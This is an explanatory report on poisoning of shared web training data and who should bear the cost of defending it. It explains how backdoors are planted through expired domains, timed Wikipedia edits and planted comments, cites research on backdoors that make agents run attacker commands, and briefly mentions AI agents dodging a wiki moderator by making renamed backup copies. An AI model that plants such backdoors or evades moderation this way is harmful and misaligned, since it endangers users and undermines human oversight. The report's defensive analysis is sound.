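# Who should bear the cost of defending shared web data against poisoning

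## What is shared web data, and who handles it before it reaches a model?

Shared web data is the collection of web pages and links to web content that many organisations use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text or images through a program that adjusts its own internal numbers until it predicts such material well. Much of this material comes from the public web, and many developers start from free copies made by others. One of the main suppliers is Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007. According to its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, its archive holds over 300 billion pages.

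Some widely used training datasets come almost entirely from Common Crawl. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, and all of the documents for two others, DCLM and FineWeb, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

Anyone can put text or images on the public web, so anyone can try to plant material there for a future model to learn. Keeping that material out takes money and labour, and whoever does the work protects many others who did none of it. Who should bear the cost depends partly on who handles the data, in what order, and how much each of them can see.

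### The path of one page

Take a page on a small gardening website: an article about pruning apple trees, a photograph, and a box underneath where readers leave comments.

The site owner decides what the page shows and whether strangers may comment on it. The owner can also turn away crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, by placing a text file called robots.txt on the site. Two lines in that file stop Common Crawl's crawler, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The crawler's visits carry the name CCBot and come from published network addresses, so the owner can use the server's log to tell them from an impostor's. Common Crawl also processes legal requests to opt out and lists them in a public registry. The server's log does not show which datasets later included the page or which models were trained on it.

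Common Crawl is a crawl provider, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. It chooses which pages to fetch and when, and generally takes only a random part of each site. The copies are stored on Amazon's cloud, where anyone may download them. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, collected between 6 and 19 November. The release is 382 tebibytes before compression (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), and a person viewing one page a second without stopping would need about seventy years to see it all. Common Crawl has each page as the server sent it that day, including any comments, but cannot tell from the copy who wrote the comments or why. It also has no earlier version to compare for more than a third of the release, because 767.9 million of the addresses were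 new to it.

The article's text goes next to a dataset maintainer, who selects and cleans crawled material and publishes it as a training dataset. The maintainer runs the text through a curation pipeline, a sequence of automatic steps. In the version Graf and colleagues took from Dolma 3, software strips the page down to plain text and drops the menus. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier keeps pages it rates more than 65% likely to be English, and a quality classifier scores the rest against a threshold that varies by topic. Another filter removes duplicates. The maintainer sets these rules and could open any page, but at this scale can read only samples. The rules check whether the text is readable, not whether it is true or why it was written. When Graf and colleagues replaced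 real comments with planted ones, they found no significant effect on how the pages fared in extraction and quality filtering.

The photograph takes another route. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, searched Common Crawl's files for image addresses and the attached ALT text, the description a browser shows when a picture fails to load. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, it downloaded the pictures, used software to score how well each one matched its text, and then discarded the pictures. LAION publishes a list of addresses and captions, while the photograph itself stays on the gardener's server, under the gardener's control.

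Anyone who wants the pictures therefore needs a download tool. LAION suggests img2dataset, which fetches each picture on the list from its original address. The programmers who maintain it may never see the images, but they decide what it checks by default, and that choice affects an unusually large number of downloads. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues logged traffic on web domains from ten such lists for *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and 77% of it carried the tool's signature.

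Text and pictures both end up with the model developer, the organisation that trains a model on them. The developer picks the datasets, decides how much of each to use, and may filter them again. Because it holds all the training data and can test the finished model, it probably knows more about the data than anyone else in the chain, though it still cannot tell who wrote the comment under the apple-tree article. Outsiders seldom have the same information. LAION (2024) complained that the makers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and other leading models do not disclose their training data or how they assemble it.

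Suppose a chain of garden centres now builds an advice chatbot on one of these models. The chain is a deployer, meaning that it uses someone else's model in a product or service. It writes the chatbot's instructions and can read what customers ask and what the model answers, but it normally has no access to the training data and must rely on its supplier's paperwork. In guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells such organisations to require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data sources behind a system. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *AI Data Security* (2025), goes further and urges them to seek formal certification that the supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromises, a supplier can give it in good faith even if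 the training data contains a planted comment that nobody has noticed.

The customer who asks the chatbot when to prune an apple tree sees only the answer.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities, and calls the recipient "downstream". A single organisation can hold several positions. OpenAI does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. This matters for who should bear the cost of defence, because a company that both trains a model and sells the product will suffer more of the damage from bad data than a charity that supplies a dataset and has no contact with customers. The chain grows longer when one developer builds on another's model, and the NSA warns that a fault in the older model can then carry over into the new one. Cen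 and colleagues note that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations produce a system jointly.

### Stored copies and lists of links

The gardener's article and photograph travelled in different forms, and the difference decides who can tamper with them later.

A stored copy does not change when the original pages do, so everyone who downloads the November 2026 crawl gets the same files. Wikipedia's "dumps" work the same way. Wikimedia, the organisation behind the encyclopedia, offers complete copies of all its public wikis for download. It released these twice a month until January 2026, then dropped the mid-month edition (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Staff confirm that a new copy now appears on the first of each month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *SQL metadata files problem*).

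When a dataset is distributed as a list of links, only the list is fixed. The maintainer looks at an address on one date, and each user downloads whatever it returns later, perhaps years later, so two laboratories can train on the same dataset with different pictures. Maintainers accept this for practical reasons, which Carlini and colleagues say include privacy, copyright and the cost of storage. The storage needed is considerable. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned-up edition of LAION's best-known dataset, lists 5.5 billion images with their captions. A maintainer can partly address the problem of changing images by publishing a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that the picture is the one the maintainer indexed, but not that it was harmless to begin with.

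Neither form is easy to correct. LAION can remove an entry from the data it controls and from future releases, but it concedes that it can do nothing about old releases that people pass around by file-sharing. A stored copy has the same problem, and it already contains the bad content.

Datasets are still published as lists of links. In 2026 LAION released LAION-BVD, a video dataset that starts from 1.3 billion video addresses in Common Crawl's files. LAION downloaded about 80 million of the videos. Users can choose versions with only the addresses or versions with the media, according to LAION's *Dataset Versions*, so one dataset can now have the weaknesses of both forms.

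### Data poisoning and three ways in

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Intent separates it from the ordinary errors that are common on the web. Graf and colleagues consider two broad aims. Some attackers want to reach the people who use a model, by teaching it to repeat a claim or recommend a product. Others want to damage the model itself, for example by making it answer questions on some topic with nonsense.

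A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a user's question. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger may find nothing wrong. The poison is also hard to find in the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre attributes this to the size and complexity of datasets, and adds that detection is harder still when the data was bad at its source.

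Researchers have described three ways for an outsider to get material into shared web data.

A linked page can change after a maintainer has listed it. Domain names are rented, and the holder must keep renewing them. If the holder stops paying, a stranger may take over the name and decide what image the old address returns. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address. It threatens datasets shared as lists of links, because each user downloads the content again.

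Someone can edit a page just before a scheduled copy is made. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. Carlini and colleagues named this attack frontrunning. Wikimedia's move to monthly copies halves the yearly opportunities for it, but the copy date remains public.

People can also add text to pages that they do not own. For example, they can post in the comment box under the apple-tree article, and the gardener need not have done anything careless beyond leaving it open. Graf and colleagues drew attention to this route in 2026, testing both comments and advertisements. They found that comments could survive into training data but advertisements did not, because the plain text that software extracts from a crawled page never includes the advertisements' content.

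Hashes can't catch a comment planted before a page was crawled, because the crawler's copy is accurate. The NSA points out that web-crawled data has no trusted curator who might notice a malicious edit, and no original vetted version to check later versions against. Someone has to judge the content itself, across billions of pages, and someone has to pay for that work.

### Who pays for clean water?

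The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) has compared the shared tools, models and datasets of machine learning to a public well. If the well is poisoned, the poison can spread to every product that draws from it. The comparison also helps explain four terms from economics and law.

Suppose a village has one well. A tannery lets waste seep into the ground, and the households that drink the water fall ill. Their illness is an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that no price reflects. The villagers could buy a filter for the well. Its protection would be a public good, which many people can use without using it up and which is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. A household that drinks the filtered water without contributing is free riding, which here means benefiting from a defence that others pay for.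 If enough households count on doing that, nobody buys the filter. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. A court might impose it on the tannery, or on a trader who bottles the water and sells it untested.

Shared web data is much like the well, except that its openness is partly a choice. One developer's download leaves as much for the next. But Common Crawl could restrict its files to people who pay, and LAION already asks people to state their affiliation before they can get Re-LAION-5B. Common Crawl keeps its archive free so that, in its words, "everyone, not just big companies" can do research with it. Charging for access would be the simplest way to fund protection, but it would defeat the purpose of the archive.

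So a gardener who deletes a planted comment, or a maintainer who catches it, helps every developer, deployer and user downstream without charging them. LAION observes that industry also trains on the open datasets, and describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources that cannot clean up the public web alone. That leaves open who pays to defend the data.

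## How easily can poisoned pages reach a model, and what harm follows?

The amount worth spending on defence depends on the expected loss, which is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million if someone planted a backdoor in its model. A filter that lowers the yearly chance of a backdoor from 2% to 1% is worth up to $100,000 a year to that developer, and more to society if customers would also lose money.

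There is no good public estimate of how easily poisoned pages in shared web data reach a model or how much harm they cause, but there is partial evidence on both. Experiments show that surprisingly few documents are enough to create a crude backdoor. Researchers have also found the output of protest tools in real crawls and, once, in a released training dataset. Evidence of harm to users is much thinner, and most of the publicised cases concern what chatbots find when they search the web, which is a separate problem from what they learned in training.

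### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters for large language models (LLMs). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Bigger models got more text, as is normal, so the training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

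The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 indicates visibly broken text, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

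Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

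These results have limits. Anthropic, the AI company whose staff took part in the work, says the team planted "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through, and the German backdoor weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number of documents to them is an extrapolation.

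### What a near-constant number does to the costs

Suppose an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, say 0.1%, a figure from earlier experiments. That would take about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used for a dataset of 260 billion tokens, and about 1.5 million for a dataset ten times larger. The attacker's costs would grow with the dataset, so developers would get protection at no extra cost when they trained on more text.

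If 250 documents are enough at any size, that free protection disappears. The attacker's costs stay the same as the dataset grows, while the defender's costs rise because every extra page might need checking. A larger dataset also gives attackers more places to plant poisoned pages. Each time developers add data for their own commercial reasons, attacks become cheaper relative to defence.

The same arithmetic limits what a filter can achieve. If it catches 90% of poisoned pages, an attacker must get 2,500 pages to the filter instead of 250. The extra work may deter an amateur, but it won't stop someone who can automate it.

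General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and compared each model with a twin trained on clean data. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Here the share matters, so a larger dataset does dilute the poison. They also proved that if training responds smoothly to small amounts of poison, a should generally equal 2, so that halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponent they measured was not a whole number. Their proposed explanation involves rare, extreme examples in the data and gives an exponent below 2, in which case small doses do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.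 For real language models this remains a hypothesis.

Still, Halder and colleagues needed larger shares of poison than backdoor studies use. A saboteur who wants to make a model worse in general must corrupt a noticeable fraction of its training data, and the developer would probably see the damage in routine tests. Backdoors need less poisoned data and are harder to notice, so they are the main reason to spend money on defense.

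### From a comment box to a training dataset

An attacker still has to get the 250 documents into the training data. They can try to buy expired domains that a dataset lists, but posting comments requires no purchase. Graf and colleagues multiplied three numbers to estimate the inclusion rate for comments, meaning the share of attempted injections that end up in the final training dataset.

They began by scanning 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Next they replaced the comments in stored copies with planted ones and ran the usual software for extracting plain text, which kept 71.9%. Then they applied the filters of the Dolma 3 pipeline. The simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filters 40.4% of what was left, and the quality filter 47.1% of the remainder, which makes 5.5% overall. The inclusion rate is therefore

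0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To land 250 poisoned pages at that rate, an attacker must try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page survives the filters | 5.5% | about 250 |

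Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. They add that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more material than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, where it makes up 0.067% of documents.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so an attacker who checked first would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. But the attacker cannot know which pages the crawler will fetch, and many sites have spam protection that is not visible in a stored copy. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, and they tested only one pipeline.

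A more serious problem is that the calculation combines two experiments that used different poison. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survived. The figure of 190,000 pages is therefore a rough estimate of what it takes to deliver the poison, and a working backdoor could require many more.

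Advertisements do not reach Common Crawl's files, because a script adds them after the page loads in a browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. Maintainers who use these files can spend their money on defenses against other kinds of poisoning.

### Does the poison survive later training?

Users rarely meet a raw model. They meet one that a developer has fine-tuned, and this may undo some of the damage for free.

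Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on data containing planted comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured brand on questions that were not in its training data. A clean model, trained without the planted comments, does so a little over half the time. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

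| Model size (parameters) | Raw model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

All five raw models absorbed the bias about equally. Fine-tuning on clean examples then removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

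The lowest dose tested was 0.001% of tokens, which for the largest model is about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many. After fine-tuning, the model preferred the promoted brand 2.3 points more often, so an advertiser could spend the money better elsewhere.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running commands on a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, but the backdoor survived. When the trigger was present, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1%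 of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A second kind of trigger was much less effective, reaching 10.5% on the largest model. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall, so a deployer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A command of the attacker's choosing could steal files or wreck a machine, which is much worse than gibberish. But this attack also used much more poison, since a share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the weaker trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%, though they trained only one model at each dose. A dangerous backdoor therefore probably needs many more documents than the 250 that sufficed for gibberish, although an attack that works on 1.4% of prompts could still do serious harm in a product with millions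 of users.

The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Larger models lost more of the planted behaviour in the brand-preference study but kept more of it in the agent study. The studies planted different behaviours (a mild preference and a fixed command) and used different fine-tuning, and nobody has tested which difference explains the result. Which finding holds for very large models affects who should pay for defences. If the brand-preference result holds, the leading developers already get much of their protection from training they would do anyway. If the agent result holds, they have the most to lose and the strongest reason of their own to pay for clean data.

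### What has turned up in real datasets

In all these experiments, researchers planted the poison themselves. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for material that other people had released, and traced tools run by opponents of AI training. Some are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages to waste their time. Others serve text and code with deliberate mistakes, in the hope that a model will learn them.

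Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for their output. They found 564 distinct documents, all from three of the addresses. A tarpit called Nepenthes produced 495 of them, and a blogger's homemade tarpit produced another 55. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, the one tool of the three designed to poison models. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. The search found nothing from the one independent copy of Poison Fountain on the list.

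They then searched a part of FineWeb containing more than 443 million documents and found a single page from the Nepenthes maze. One page of nonsense will not change a model, but it shows that junk generated by a protest tool can reach a dataset that developers use.

How much more harm could follow depends on the filters applied to training data. Zhang and colleagues collected code from Poison Fountain and found that 66.5% of a hand-checked sample was defective. They ran the code through StarCoder2, a public pipeline for curating code, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The pipeline checks whether code is well formed but doesn't test whether it does what it should. The comparison assumes that someone uploads the bad code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 draws on repositories rather than web crawls.

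Three text pipelines kept very different shares of prose from the same service, ranging from 0.1% to 50.8%. The 0.13% inclusion rate for comments comes from one pipeline, so it might be quite different for another dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

State-linked networks work on a larger scale. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab believes the network "almost certainly" aims to influence language models, which would make this data poisoning in the full sense.

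To test whether such material reaches a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, were harmless because, like advertisements, they loaded their text by script, so the crawler saved the pages without it.

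DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show that they had reached any model. The RT article shows that a model had memorised propaganda that RT wrote for human readers.

The largest measured example comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated news with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. They found that 3.1 million documents in the dataset, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the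 term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text, so a maintainer who blocked the official sources would miss most of the matches.

### What harm has reached users?

The same study in *Nature* offers the best evidence that web content of this kind changes the answers people get. When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The team then trained an open model, Llama 2 13b, on additional state-scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of these, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese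 than in English. Across 37 countries, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Several results held when the team repeated the tests on newer models.

The cross-country result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive. Together, the pieces make a good case. But the researchers think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, so it falls outside the definition of data poisoning. It is still a useful guide to the kind of loss to expect from poisoning. A slanted answer about politics has no obvious price. The loss falls on the reader and anyone affected by what the reader then does, and little of it shows up in the developer's accounts.

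Many reports about propaganda in chatbots describe something else. An assistant that searches the web before answering can quote a page published that morning, which no model has trained on. Three studies from 2026 show how common this is:

- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6% of cases, against 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations, and overt Russian state media and institutions dominated. The answers were generally factual, and the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, since citations did not rise before the vote.
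- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. GDI deliberately chose topics that mainstream news had barely covered, so the figure describes a weak spot and says little about everyday use.
- The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52% rebutted them.

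These studies document misleading answers in products that people use, but none of them shows that training data was the cause. No one has traced such answers to poisoned training data.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a widely used model through shared web data. Such backdoors could exist undetected, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger, and few outsiders can inspect the training data of commercial models. A more reassuring possible explanation is that attackers have a faster method. Someone who wants to mislead chatbot users can publish a page and have an assistant quote it within days, whereas poisoning a model means waiting months for a crawl, a dataset and a training run, any of which may drop the page.

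Poisoned search results are also easier to fix than poisoned training data. As DFRLab points out, a company can block a bad site from its assistant's searches once it knows about the site. DFRLab says that removing something a model has already learned requires a complete and extremely expensive retraining, although the brand experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove part of the effect for much less. With either method, every developer that used the dataset must first discover that something is wrong.

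## What can each party do to defend the data, and at what cost?

The best-documented repair of shared web data concerns lists of links. Carlini and colleagues showed that in 2023, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. An attacker might need to control far fewer. When the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, the attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model mislabel a chosen image. The team looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none.

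The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets it had studied and recommended publishing a hash for each image. Six of the datasets now have hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and two versions of Conceptual Captions. The team did much of the remaining work itself, adding hash checking to img2dataset, the main download tool, and hosting backup hashes for datasets whose original images it still had. Five of the nine researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so a large model developer was in effect paying for a defence that anyone could use for free.

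### What a hash check costs

Hashing an image takes little work if the maintainer does it while it still has the file. Doing it later means downloading everything again, which for LAION-5B took ten machines seven days and produced 240 terabytes of files, according to Beaumont's documentation for *img2dataset* (2021). Late hashes also protect less, because a hash made after an attacker has replaced an image will match the replacement. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

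The larger drawback is lost data, because websites resize, crop and recompress images for ordinary reasons, after which the hashes no longer match. Carlini and colleagues had the images from the smaller version of Conceptual Captions as they were in 2018, and downloaded the same links again in 2023.

| Conceptual Captions images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
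| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who accepted only matching images would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million still available, or 62%. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.08% of this dataset, or about 2,600 images. The check would exclude those images, but it would also discard a far larger number of harmless ones. For a developer who thinks an attack unlikely, the loss of data outweighs the protection.

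The maintainer could lose fewer pictures by using perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this type, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches one. The maintainer could also publish the pictures themselves instead of links. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 240 terabytes would cost about $4,800 a month, excluding downloads. A large company could easily afford that, but it would still face the copyright and privacy problems that led maintainers to publish links.

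### Why so few people check

img2dataset calculates a hash for every image it downloads, but compares it with the maintainer's hash only if the user turns that option on. LAION counts the tool among its own projects in LAION's *Open by default*, so LAION's users have to choose protection for themselves. The documentation offers the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Given the figures for Conceptual Captions, that is a fair warning, and it probably explains the default.

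A published hash protects users only if their download tool checks it. Two older datasets of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. The datasets' maintainers supplied no download tool, so volunteers wrote their own. Among the six most popular scripts for each dataset, the team found only one that could check hashes, and the PubFig script required a separate program to do so. Volunteers who write such scripts want them to deliver as many pictures as possible, and checking hashes reduces the number.

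Three more datasets with linked images (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) appeared in 2023, after the team had made the attack public, and none had hashes. The most likely reason is that the incentives had not changed. Maintainers do the extra work of providing hashes, users who check them lose data, and most of the benefit goes to people further downstream.

Nobody appears to have counted how many datasets have adopted hashes since 2024. Hash comparison is still off by default in the current version of img2dataset, and maintainers still publish lists of links, including the 1.3 billion video addresses behind LAION-BVD. Exact hashes would probably work even less well for video, because platforms often recompress uploads.

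The hashes did have one unplanned benefit. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION had computed hashes that March because of the poisoning research, so it could compare them with child protection organisations' lists of known abuse images and remove 2,236 links without anyone having to open one. LAION still kept the dataset offline for more than eight months during the repair, which gives some idea of how long it can take to clean a published dataset.

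### Buying time for Wikipedia's moderators

Hashes can't stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits an article just before Wikipedia is copied, so the defence is to give volunteers more time to revert malicious edits. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, Wikimedia's software copied articles in a fixed order, and they could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker with good timing could have planted edits in 6.5% of English-language articles.

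They proposed two changes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to strike. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be visible for only about a tenth of the copying period:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9

The team estimated that 89.5% of articles would be protected. Copying already took nearly a day, so the main cost would be reprogramming. The protection weakens if an attacker uses many accounts to restore each edit after a volunteer deletes it.

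Wikimedia could also make the copy, hold it for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Volunteers reverted about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would cut the vandalism left in the copy from about 50% to 10%. The data would be a day older, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to train.

Both changes depend on someone noticing the edit, so they would do little against subtle falsehoods or in languages with few moderators. Of the 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Small teams of volunteers can also be badly outnumbered. In June 2026, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, AI agents made about 13,000 edits in a week on a dormant wiki for German developers. A moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical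 order, and the agents responded by making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. It is unclear whether Wikimedia adopted either defence. Wikimedia would have to do the work but would get little of the benefit, because its readers use the live site, where volunteers have usually already removed the vandalism.

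### Signed records and public logs

A provenance record states where data came from and how it was later changed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes what such a record could contain for a trained model: the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training code, the settings, and a hash of the finished model. The developer signs the record, and a deployer can then confirm that the record belongs to the exact file they downloaded. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces such a signed list for every training job. Without these checks, a deployer must trust the developer's description of the training data.

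A public log makes records about datasets harder to falsify. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends that developers enter the hashes of their datasets, before training starts, in a log that accepts additions but no changes. A developer who later discovered an embarrassing source could not secretly alter the entry. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar log for the datasets themselves, modelled on the public logs that help expose fraudulent website certificates. If someone broke into a maintainer's account and gave certain users a different version, the log would reveal the mismatch.

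None of this detects poison. The planted comment under the apple-tree article would have a record with the right address, the right date and a valid signature. The records are also only as accurate as the information entered in them, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research that found many widely used datasets had missing or ambiguous information about sources and licences.

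Records become most useful after someone finds poison. If a maintainer discovers a bad page in one version of a dataset, good records show which models were trained on that version, so other developers need not worry about it. Computing hashes and signatures costs very little compared with training a model. Disclosure is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that names its sources may help its competitors or invite copyright claims. Publishing only the hashes would avoid most of that risk, but outsiders could then recognise only the datasets they already had. The developer bears the expense and the risk, while deployers and investigators get most of the benefit.

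### Site owners and crawl providers

The gardener could require readers to log in before commenting, limit how often each person posts, or install a tool that flags repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues recommend all three. They also point out that an unusually large share of comment sections depends on one program. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comment sections in their sample, and the default settings in their test installation accepted anonymous comments.

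Changing those defaults could therefore achieve more than thousands of gardeners acting separately. If every WordPress site blocked automated comments and no other site changed anything, the attacker from the earlier calculation would have to try about 1.3 million pages, instead of about 190,000, to poison 250 of them. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many existing sites would keep their old settings and attackers can open accounts. Site owners would spend time on moderation and lose some genuine comments, but they would also get less spam, which gives them their own reason to act.

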